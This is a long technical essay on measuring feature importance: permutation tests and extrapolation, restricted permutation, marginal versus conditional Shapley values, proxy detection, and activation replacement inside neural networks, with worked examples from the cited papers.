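A tree divides the feature space into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a leaf. Every leaf contains training rows, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must extend to where the data are. If the shuffle changes $x_2$ to 0.9 in a row at $(0.1, 0.1)$, the right prediction is still 0.1. In some trees, the leaf that covers $(0.1, 0.9)$ extends down to the rows near $(0.1, 0.1)$, and the tree predicts about 0.1. In others, it extends sideways to the rows near $(0.9, 0.9)$,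 and the tree predicts about 0.9. If half the trees predict each value, the forest predicts 0.5, and the test attributes a change of 0.4 to $x_2$ even though the outcome would not change.

This doesn't fully explain the ten-feature result, where both correlated features rose in the ranking. If the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, the same two groups of trees predict about 0.2 and 1.8 at $(0.1, 0.9)$, and their average of 1.0 happens to be correct. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this and offer a second explanation. The two features rise and fall together, so together they carry a stronger signal than any single feature. The trees therefore split on at least one of them more often, which makes the forest's predictions less flattened near the ends of the features' range. On this account, part of the distortion arises during training, before any feature is shuffled.

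Hooker and Mentch found a different problem in neural networks, which have no leaves. They trained 100 networks on data of the same kind, and their predictions varied much more from network to network away from the data than near it. In the formula above, errors in random directions cancel in the middle term but not in the squared one, so they still inflate the average score.

### Restricting the shuffle

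In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-feature test with different software and 50 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were again inflated, but the neural network's scores, like the linear model's, stayed close to those for independent features. These two models explained about 99% of the variance in new data, while the forest explained 85%. The distortion in the network's scores in the original experiment was therefore not inevitable, and probably depended on how Hooker and Mentch trained the network.

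Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless count the network's and the linear model's scores as wrong. The "ground truth" they use for $x_1$ at this correlation is 0.033, which is the conditional score of the true function. The marginal score of the same function is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.167$ at every correlation. Compared with 0.167, the network's and the linear model's scores are about right, and only the forest's is wrong.

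The same difficulty affects a real-data example from Hooker and Mentch. In a forest that predicts hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it but low when they then retrained the forest. They warn that an analyst who screens features by shuffling might keep temperature and drop the year. But season largely predicts temperature, so a retrained forest can use season instead. The two ranks would therefore differ even if the original forest extrapolated perfectly, so a gap between a marginal and a conditional score does not measure extrapolation error.

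Borgonovo and colleagues' main remedy is a restricted permutation, a conditional replacement that works on ranks. It converts the features to a normal scale, as a Gaussian copula does, but then predicts the tested feature from the others with a flexible regression and shuffles the prediction errors among the rows. Converting back maps quantiles to quantiles, so the new value always lies within the feature's own range. Shuffling the errors on the original scale, as Fisher and colleagues do, can produce values outside that range. If a Gaussian copula describes the features, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. A second version uses knockoffs instead of shuffled errors. In the ten-feature test, both versions came close to 0.033 for the linear model and the network, and varied more for the forest.

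They also tried the method on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. Their most accurate model was a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features, which explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Freely shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The house values have a variance of only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled rows than a model that always predicts the average. The restricted shuffle raised the error by 0.72. The Shapley values, which also combine features from different rows, were just as extreme. For one house with a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the tax rate received a Shapley value of 448, and the calculation used predictions as low as −1,000.

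The linear regression, which was safe in the simulation, extrapolated worst here, probably because of its product terms. Thirteen features have 78 pairwise products, many of them correlated, and training can give these products large coefficients whose contributions cancel on real rows but not on shuffled ones. The forest was the least affected of the three models on these data. Its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they cannot fall outside the range of those outcomes. No model type is safe in general, because the distortion depends on how the model's extrapolation compares with the truth.

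The knockoff version gave ZN a score of 54, which is 75 times the score from the other restricted shuffle. In theory, the two should agree whenever a Gaussian copula describes the features, so either that assumption or the estimation failed on these data. An analyst who restricts the shuffle still has to check the restriction. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of the model's predictions before and after each shuffle. For ZN, the free shuffle produced a long tail of extreme predictions, and the restricted one removed it. The plot doesn't require a model of the features and works for any type of predictive model.

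### A test for distant rows

Restricted permutation takes more work than a plain shuffle, so it would help to know when a plain shuffle is good enough. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a significance test for random forests. They measure how far a row $x$ lies from the training rows that determine its prediction, which are the rows in the same leaf. With $\mathcal{L}_i(x)$ for those rows in tree $i$ and $d$ for distance, the average over $t$ trees is

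$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{x_\ell \in \mathcal{L}_i(x)} d(x, x_\ell)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}|\mathcal{L}_i(x)|}$$

This distance is never zero, even for ordinary rows, so it needs a baseline. Before training, Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers independent of everything else. Shuffling that column produces rows with the same distribution as the real ones. They compare the distances after shuffling a real feature with those after shuffling the random column. To get a p-value, they randomly swap the two labels within each pair of distances many times and count how often the average difference is at least as extreme as the observed one.

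In the first simulation, the outcome is the sum of eight features, two of which have a correlation of 0.75, and each dataset has 500 rows. The p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002 in most runs, and the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, but each determines the other except for its sign. Restricted permutation by ranks would fail on this pair because the sine is equally likely to be positive or negative for any given cosine. The regression therefore predicts the same middle value for every row, and shuffling the errors is the same as shuffling the feature freely.

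Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the truth, as Borgonovo and colleagues do, so some of what they call inflation is the difference between the two rules. One of their simulations gives stronger evidence. It has eight features: six form two blocks of three, with a correlation of 0.75 within each block, and the other two are independent. If the outcome is again the sum of all eight and each has variance 1, the true function has a marginal score of 2 for every feature. Its conditional scores are about 0.71 for the six correlated features and 2 for the independent ones. The forest's permutation scores put the two independent features last. They should tie with the others under marginal replacement and come first under conditional replacement, so the forest's ranking was wrong by either standard.

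When Foote and Krizanc lowered the correlation in one block to 0.25, the middle half of that block's p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and the permutation scores were only slightly inflated. They advise against a fixed cutoff of 0.05 because even a little extrapolation can change a close ranking.

The test breaks down when there are many features, because distances between rows then all become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose as the number of features grew, whichever distance measure Foote and Krizanc used. For data on 630 genes from prostate patients, they combined the genes into seven components and tested those, which works but gives scores for components instead of genes. A small p-value also indicates only that the shuffled rows are far from the relevant training rows. The forest may still predict well on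 those shuffled rows, and the test doesn't estimate how wrong the score is.

### The case for testing off the data

A model gives an output for every input it accepts, and its outputs for unusual inputs are as much a part of the function as its other outputs. Zhu and Apley want importance scores to avoid extrapolation, but they also write that a score can at most interpret the given model accurately, and that a poor fit is a fault of the model. Hooker and colleagues similarly limit their criticism. They want to estimate the true function's score, and they distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as fixed and summarizes its behaviour.

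Changing one input alone is also something that happens. If a clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the spending field stays as it was. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe an argument by Janzing and colleagues that rests on this distinction between a real quantity and the number that somebody enters into the model. Overwriting the number has no effect on the other inputs. In causal notation, where $do$ means setting a value from outside,

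$$P\left(X_{-j} \mid do(X_j = a)\right) = P(X_{-j})$$

Forced replacement therefore correctly measures the effect of overwriting an input. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features. That is too strong, because the equation is about entries in a form, while a bank may want to know about the applicants it actually sees. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement for risk management for this reason. They object that forced replacement evaluates the model where no data ever fall and gives implausibly large scores to correlated features.

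The practical risk depends on how often the feature's value stops matching the other inputs. Suppose that in a share $q$ of future rows a fault replaces the feature with an unrelated value from the same distribution, and nothing else changes. The expected loss then rises by $qR_j$, where $R_j$ is the marginal score. For ZN in the Boston regression, a fault in 1% of rows would add about 2.2 to the model's ordinary squared error of about 7.3, an increase of 30%. The restricted score of 0.72 does not reflect this increase. The model would make extreme predictions on the faulty rows even if they are absurd as estimates of house prices.

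The drawback is that the data don't determine how a model should behave on inputs it has never seen. Taufiq and colleagues point out that a model can match the true function on the data, with no training or test error, and still get very different scores from that function because the two differ elsewhere. They also warn that someone can alter a model's off-distribution behaviour so that scores computed by forcing feature values hide a feature the model relies on.

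They propose keeping forced replacement but restricting it to a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of inputs that matter. For a single feature, they draw a value from the marginal distribution and discard it if the resulting row falls outside $\mathcal{Z}$. In practice, they use a classifier to identify which rows are inside. The draws differ from conditional ones because every value that stays inside $\mathcal{Z}$ keeps its marginal weight, however unusual it is given the other features. $\mathcal{Z}$ can be the region where the data lie, or any other region the analyst cares about. If she expects spending to track income less closely in a recession, she can include the resulting combinations and still leave out an income of 2,000 with spending of 9,000.

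### When an inflated score is an error

Whether a high score is a mistake depends on what an analyst concludes from it. In the forest trained on $x_1$ plus noise, she would be wrong to conclude from the positive score of $x_2$ that $x_2$ helps to predict the outcome. She would also be wrong to conclude that the forest usually relies on $x_2$, because its predictions hardly depend on $x_2$ for rows like the training data. But she would be right to conclude that a faulty reading of $x_2$ could change the forest's predictions.

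Scores that misrepresent the data can lead analysts to select features poorly. Hooker and colleagues describe backward elimination, which repeatedly drops the feature with the lowest score and retrains the model. This procedure keeps correlated features with inflated scores and drops features with larger effects, so the final set can consist of features that mostly duplicate each other.

An analyst who has chosen a region $\mathcal{Z}$ can also keep all the draws and report where the score comes from. If $\Delta$ is the change in output, then

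$$D_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^2\,\mathbf{1}(\tilde{X} \in \mathcal{Z})\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^2\,\mathbf{1}(\tilde{X} \notin \mathcal{Z})\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\mathcal{Z}$ as the support of the data, the part inside describes changes between inputs that can occur, and the part outside describes the model's response to inputs that it has never met. For the two sensors that always agree, the whole marginal score of $K^2/2$ for the second sensor is in the outside part.

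## Credit for features the model does not read

A single-feature test always gives an unused feature a score of 0, but Shapley values, a standard way to divide one prediction among its features, require the analyst to remove several features at once. If she estimates the missing features from the remaining ones, an unused feature can get as much credit as the feature the model uses.

### Adding features in every order

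Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. When they are applied to a model, the features take the place of the team members. The analyst needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output for one applicant when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The value $v(\emptyset)$ is the average output over all applicants, and the value for the full set of features is the applicant's own output, $f(x)$.

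The analyst reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in $v$ when it joins. Because the credit depends on the order, she averages it over every possible order. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. In any order, the changes add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$, so the Shapley values do too.

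Suppose the average credit score is 600. For one applicant, knowing only her income raises the expected score to 640, knowing only her spending lowers it to 590, and knowing both gives 620. If income is counted first, it gets 40 points and spending gets −20. If spending is counted first, it gets −10 and income gets 30. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 35 and spending gets −15, which add up to the 20 points by which her score exceeds 600.

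None of this settles what the model returns when some features are missing. The two usual answers are

$$\text{marginal:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right]$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the set of missing features. The marginal version, also called interventional, takes all the missing values from the record of one random applicant. They keep their links to each other but lose their links to the known features. The conditional version, also called observational, takes them from applicants who share the known values. Both average the output over many draws. When only feature $j$ is missing, $f(x) - v(N \setminus \{j\})$ is the average change in output from a single-feature test, so such a test covers only the orders in which $j$ comes last.

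### Half the credit for an unused copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$.

| Known features | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
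| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | $1/2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The two versions differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing. Conditional replacement then recovers $x_1$ exactly from its copy, $x_2$, so the model returns the right answer. Marginal replacement draws $x_1$ from a random row, so the average output stays at 1/2.

There are two orders, and the conditional Shapley value of $x_2$ averages over them:

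$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1 - x_1\right) = \tfrac{x_1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Under conditional replacement, $x_2$ gets a credit of 1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0, the same as $x_1$, the feature the model uses. Under marginal replacement, $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets the full $x_1 - 1/2$.

All the credit for $x_2$ comes from the order in which it joins first. In the other order, $x_1$ is already known, so $x_2$ adds nothing. A single-feature conditional test corresponds to this second order, so it gives $x_2$ a score of 0.

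The copies do not have to be exact. Let both features be standard normal with correlation $\rho$, and let the model still return $x_1$. Someone who knows only $x_2$ expects an output of $\rho x_2$, so the conditional Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_2$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, take an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. The output is 0, which is the average, but $x_2$ gets a credit of 0.45 and $x_1$ gets −0.45. An analyst who learned $x_2$ first would expect an output of 0.9, then find that it is 0 after learning $x_1$.

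A player who never changes the team's earnings gets a Shapley value of zero. Janzing and colleagues point out that this property concerns $v$, not $f$. Under conditional replacement, $x_2$ changes $v$ although it never changes $f$, so it can receive credit. Under marginal replacement, a feature that $f$ ignores cannot change $v$ either.

### The causal argument for marginal replacement

In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. They defined the values with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is exact when the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland tried to improve the approximation by estimating the conditional distribution with a normal distribution, a copula, or a method that gives more weight to rows close to the known values. Janzing and colleagues argue that the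 marginal version was the right quantity and that these changes replace it with the wrong one.

1. A program's inputs cause its output. "Output" here means the number the program returns, as opposed to the real outcome it predicts.
2. An input is distinct from the real quantity it records, as a mistyped income shows.
3. Changing some entries leaves the others alone, so the others keep their usual joint distribution.
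4. To credit the known features is to ask what happens to the output when somebody sets their entries to the given values.

The first three steps give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right]$$

which is the marginal value function. The equation holds whatever the causal relation between income and spending in real life, so the analyst doesn't need to know that relation. Observing an income of 2,000 is different from setting it, because applicants who earn 2,000 also tend to spend little. Their average credit score therefore reflects their low spending as well as their income.

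The disagreement is about the fourth step, since the first three are hard to dispute. A bank may instead want to know how its average score for people who earn 2,000 differs from its average for everybody, and the conditional value function correctly gives that difference. Janzing and colleagues treat the credit for $x_2$ as proof that the conditional version is flawed, but the credit is a flaw only if the score is meant to describe the formula.

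### Two models that agree on the data

A score that describes the formula can hide how the model treats people, according to Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Suppose a model uses sex, $x_1$, and a function $\psi$ of the other features gives everyone's sex correctly. An engineer can then substitute $\psi$ for $x_1$ throughout:

$$\tilde{f}(x_{-1}) = f\left(\psi(x_{-1}), x_{-1}\right)$$

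The new model gives the same output as the original for every real person, but it does not read the entry for sex. The marginal Shapley value of sex therefore drops to 0. The conditional value stays the same, because conditional replacement runs the model only on combinations that can occur, and the two models give the same output on those.

Frye and colleagues tried this on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network on 13 features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when they switched the entry for sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. The marginal value of sex was zero for the retrained network, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

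The zero correctly describes the second network, since changing the entry for sex no longer changes its output. It does not imply that the network gives men and women the same predictions on average. But the experiment does not show that the second network learned to reconstruct sex from the other features. The first network may have relied on the entry only slightly, in which case the two networks' predictions would agree for most people anyway. The conditional values would also stay similar, because they reflect the association between sex and the other features the networks use.

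Conditional values are the same for all models that agree on the data, so a developer cannot use them to check whether a colleague really removed the sex variable from the code. For example, the models $a x_1 + (1-a) x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies with mean 0, all agree on the data. Conditional replacement gives each copy half the output for every $a$. Marginal replacement gives $a x_1$ to the first copy and $(1-a)x_2$ to the second, so by choosing $a$ we can make the marginal value of $x_1$ any multiple of its conditional value.

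For a model that predicts as well as possible, the conditional $v(S)$ is the true probability of the outcome given the features in $S$, so a feature gets credit for how well it predicts the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, each recording whether the person had taken some other drug. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. This supports using conditional values to summarize how well each feature predicts the outcome, at least for a forest that fits well.

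### Looking for proxies

A proxy is a feature that stands in for another one, such as a protected attribute that lenders may not use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions the classic case of redlining, in which US lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, which excluded many Black applicants. A model that reads the neighbourhood but not the applicant's race can have the same effect. For that model, the marginal Shapley value of race would be 0, but the conditional value generally would not.

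Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with body mass index. They used a US health survey of 25,535 people to fit a linear model of death within five years. The model read age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they scored body mass index as well, it got no credit under marginal replacement. It got some credit under conditional replacement because it is correlated with features the model reads. They suggest that the same calculation could detect a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

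We can work out what such a score measures. Let $A$ be a protected attribute that the model does not read. Its conditional Shapley value for a person with $A = a$ is a weighted average, over sets $S$ of the other features, of the differences

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid x_S, A = a\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid x_S\right]$$

If $S$ is empty, this is the difference between the group's average output and the average output for everyone. If $S$ contains some features, it measures how much group membership still predicts the output among people who share those features. Once $S$ contains everything the model reads, the difference is 0.

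Suppose the model reads only one feature, the overall average approval probability is 40%, and one group's average is 30%. The protected attribute then gets a credit of −5 percentage points for each member of that group, half the gap between the two averages. The analyst could have found that gap by comparing the averages, without estimating any conditional distribution. Chen and colleagues likewise note other ways to find proxies, such as correlation analysis.

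The score does not show whether the association is objectionable. If a bank uses income and one group earns more on average, group membership gets credit whether or not the bank has a good reason to use income. The score also does not identify the proxy, because the credit goes to the protected attribute and not to the neighbourhood. Marginal values help identify the proxy because they show which features the model uses.

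### Which features take part

An analyst computing conditional values must first choose which features to score, and this choice affects the results even for features that the model ignores. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a model with a duplicated feature. For a simple case, take the product $f(x) = x_A x_B$ at the input $x_A = x_B = 1$, where the two features are independent with mean 0. If only one feature is known, the expected output is 0. The feature added second therefore gets the whole output of 1, and each feature averages 1/2 over the two orders.

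Now the analyst adds $C$, an exact copy of $B$ that the model ignores. The pair is complete as soon as $A$ and either copy are known. $A$ completes it in four of the six orders, $B$ in one and $C$ in one, so their values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The credit for $B$ has fallen from 1/2 to 1/6 although the model is the same, and $B$ and $C$ together get only 1/3. If $B$ were a sensitive attribute, two auditors of the same model could report very different values for it because only one included $C$. For the mortality model, including body mass index similarly made the other features relatively less important. Under marginal replacement, $C$ would get 0, and $A$ and $B$ would keep 1/2 each.

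As a partial remedy, Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019 to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If $B$ causes $C$, $C$ always joins after $B$ and gets 0. In the product example, $A$ completes the pair in two of the three remaining orders, so if the orders have equal weight, $A$ gets 2/3 and $B$ gets 1/3. These are not the original values of $A$ and $B$, although Kumar and colleagues state that the method restores them. Kumar and colleagues also object that the results depend on how much the analyst knows about causes.

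Kumar and colleagues also object to marginal replacement because it makes the model extrapolate. This can happen, for example, when a feature is the product of two others and its value is replaced with one from another row. They call the choice between marginal and conditional replacement a "catch-22" and advise against Shapley values as a general measure of importance. One of their objections applies even to independent features, where the two versions agree. If the model returns the product of independent features, each with mean 0, every feature gets an equal share of the credit, no matter how far its value is from its mean.

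### Experiments with a built-in answer

Several experiments compare the two versions against an answer assumed to be correct, and the choice of that answer can decide the result in advance. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models on simulated normal data and on smartphone sensor readings. They took the correct contribution of feature $j$ to be $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The marginal estimates could therefore differ from the correct answer only through estimation error, while exact conditional values would count as wrong whenever correlation changed them.

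The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues has the same problem. It used forced replacement, resetting up to ten features per applicant to their means. In a logistic regression the log odds of default are linear in the features, so resetting feature $j$ lowers them by exactly $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$. Ranking by marginal values therefore guarantees the largest possible total reduction after every step. A test that let correlated features change along with the reset one would not favour marginal values in this way.

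The experiment does show which entries in the bank's form most affect its prediction. That is only partly useful to a rejected applicant, who cannot change her age. Kumar and colleagues add that a large Shapley value does not even indicate whether to raise or lower the feature. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ and $x$ is standard normal. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ has the highest possible output, 2. Her feature gets a Shapley value of 2, but any change to it would lower her score.

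In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated the drug response from 40 known genes, so the correct answer did not depend on either conditional or marginal values. Conditional values recovered more of these genes from the Lasso than marginal values did.

A smaller simulation in the same paper shows how this happens. The model is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, the features have mean 0, and every feature of the input equals 1. Marginal replacement gives the features credit of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.99, the conditional values are 1, 2.495 and 2.505, so the correlated pair shares its credit almost equally. This sharing gives credit to genes that the Lasso dropped, including some of the 40, but it must also give credit to genes that merely resemble a causal one. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, whereas the elastic net that did about as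 well with marginal values took seconds to fit.

Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on 10,000 generated rows of 20 features. Each row had a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of the rows, every feature was a noisy reading of the hidden value. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made those rows outliers. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual rows, detected them all. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. Marginal values failed in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more, while conditional values failed far less often.

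The ranking errors probably came from the forest's uneven scores on mixed rows it had never seen. Marginal replacement creates new outliers by mixing rows with hidden values of 0 and 1, but this alone would not change the ranking. A perfect detector would return 1 for any row with mixed values and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the noise and the rare outliers among the replacement rows, marginal replacement would then give 0.1 to each of the first five features and 0.033 to each of the others, while conditional replacement would give 0.15 and 0.017. Both rankings are right, but the ratio is 3 to 1 under marginal replacement and 9 to 1 under conditional replacement, and the forest's uneven scores could easily overturn the smaller margin. The experiment is therefore evidence of extrapolation error more than of a fault in the marginal definition.

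### Confidence intervals and causal context

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice between marginal and conditional replacement still unsettled and treats the two as answers to different questions. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use marginal replacement by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that default for tabular data, and suggests also discussing conditional values when features are structurally correlated, for instance when one column is a function of another.

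Gnasso provides confidence intervals for a conditional score that covers a whole population. The score uses the value function

$$V(S) = -\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - v(S))^2\right]$$

where $v(S)$ is the conditional version. A feature gets credit for reducing the squared error of someone who tries to guess the model's output from the known features. For the model that returns $x_1$, with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, the unused $x_2$ gets $\rho^2/2$. At $\rho = 0.9$ that is 0.405 out of a total of 1. With enough data, a significance test on this score will therefore find $x_2$ important. The test would be right that $x_2$ carries information about the output, but an analyst who concluded that the formula contains $x_2$ would be wrong.

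If an analyst estimating $V$ averages $B$ random draws to estimate $v(S)$ and then squares the error, the result is too large on average by the variance of one draw divided by $B$. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes an error from each and multiplies the two errors. Because the halves are independent, the extra term disappears. In a simulation with 500 rows and 100 repetitions, the 95% intervals contained the true score 91% to 96% of the time. However, the simulated features were independent, so the marginal and conditional scores were equal. The result is therefore weak evidence about coverage when features are correlated and the intervals also depend on a good estimate of the conditional distribution.

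Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that conditional values can mislead even someone who only wants to learn about the data. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Measured glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast, $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$ (0 or 1), and on noise $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but if we know the glucose level, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it explains the high reading. This is collider bias, in which two independent causes become dependent once we fix their common effect. For a reading of 115, the probability of diabetes is about 90% if the patient ate no carbohydrates and below 0.1% after an average breakfast of $C = 60$. Large breakfasts therefore get negative Shapley values, and a reader might conclude that they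 protect against diabetes.

To remove the bias, Martin and Haufe propose causal-context Shapley values. They observe the feature under study as usual but treat the other known features, the context $S$, as if somebody had set them:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(S)\right]$$

Averaging these differences with the usual Shapley weights gives the new value. If somebody sets the patient's glucose directly, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast gives no information about diabetes, and breakfast gets 0. Glucose gets all the credit, including the credit for being easier to interpret when breakfast is known.

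This method intervenes on the patient's actual glucose, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the values entered into a program. The analyst therefore needs to know the causal relations between the features and the outcome, and the method assumes that these variables have no hidden common causes. It also requires two fitted models for each feature and each context, which soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

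The new values describe the outcome rather than a particular program. A program that predicts diabetes accurately from glucose and breakfast must use breakfast. At a glucose reading of 115, changing the breakfast entry from 0 to 60 would lower its prediction from about 90% to almost nothing. Giving breakfast a credit of 0 is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know what is associated with diabetes, but it would badly mislead someone auditing the program.

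A reader cannot interpret a published Shapley value without knowing which version the researchers used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, proposes a ten-item reporting checklist that includes the version, what counts as a feature, which reference data supply the missing values, the number of samples and which known problems apply. The checklist is not an agreed standard. One worked example is a report on a credit-risk model with 14 features, scored by marginal replacement with 1,000 reference rows. The report includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. For conditional values, researchers should also list every feature they scored, including any that the model does not read, because adding one can change the values of all the others.

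## Replacing activations inside a neural network

The replacement rules for activations inside a neural network are the same as for income and spending. Unlike income and spending, though, the activations all come from one input that the network processes, so once we know enough of them, the rest cannot vary.

### Heads, neurons and latents

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream for each word position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An attention head adds information from other positions. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and its neurons are the intermediate numbers it computes. The five language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but at least 229,376 neurons.

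An attention head's output is a vector, so testing one head means replacing many coordinates at once. If the replacement values all come from the same other prompt, the coordinates stay correlated with each other and lose only their correlations with the rest of the network's activations.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes its score hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Leaving out a constant,

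$$h = \sum_j z_j d_j + e$$

where $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $z_j$ is its strength on this input, and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each coordinate $z_j$ is a latent, and on any one input most latents are zero. Setting latent $j$ to zero subtracts $z_j d_j$ from $h$, which usually changes many neurons at once.

### Choosing what to condition on

Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron, because the input determines them all. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit by treating a network as a causal model in which only the input can vary. If no two prompts in the data produce exactly the same values in all the other neurons, those values identify the prompt. Conditional replacement can then only draw the neuron's original value, so every neuron scores 0.

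In a layer with thousands of neurons, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations in every neuron other than the one being tested. An analyst who uses regression to predict that neuron's activation from the rest will still get a nonzero score, but the score depends on both the network and how well the regression fits.

She therefore has to condition on less. She can choose a property $C(x)$ of the input and take the replacement from another input, the donor, with the same property:

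$$\tilde{A}_j = A_j(x'), \qquad x' \sim P\left(x' \mid C(x') = C(x)\right)$$

If $C$ is the same for all inputs, any input can be the donor, which is marginal replacement. If $C$ identifies the input, the only possible donor is the input itself, so the activation doesn't change. For a linear term $wA_j$, the score is $2w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(A_j \mid C)]$, which never increases as $C$ becomes more detailed.

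Suppose a neuron is active on sentences such as "The keys near the cabinet are". Its activation has variance 5, of which 4 comes from whether the subject is singular or plural and 1 from the topic, and the two are independent. With $w = 1$ and any sentence as the donor, the score is 10. The score is 8 if the donor has the same topic, 2 if its subject has the same number, and 0 if it matches in both. The analyst's choice of $C$ determines which information the test can detect.

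The common replacement rules for activations correspond to different choices of $C$:

| Replacement | Donor | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | None | Nothing specific to this input |
| Resample ablation | Any input in the dataset | Only the component's usual range of values |
| Counterfactual ablation | The same prompt with one detail changed | The rest of the prompt |
| Causal scrubbing | An input that agrees on a chosen feature | That feature |
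| Conditioning on all other activations | In practice, the input itself | Everything |

Counterfactual ablation and causal scrubbing are nearly opposites. With counterfactual ablation, an analyst who thinks a head carries the subject's grammatical number changes only that number and expects the verb to change. With causal scrubbing, she keeps the number, changes everything else, and expects the verb to stay the same.

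Some experiments combine the two. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Gemma 3 27B reports its confidence in an answer. They replaced the activation at the line break after the answer with the activation from another question, the donor. When both answers had high confidence or both had low confidence, the swap measured the disruption caused by inserting any foreign activation. When the answers differed in confidence, the reported confidence moved towards the donor's by more than that disruption could explain. Choosing donors at random would have mixed these two effects.

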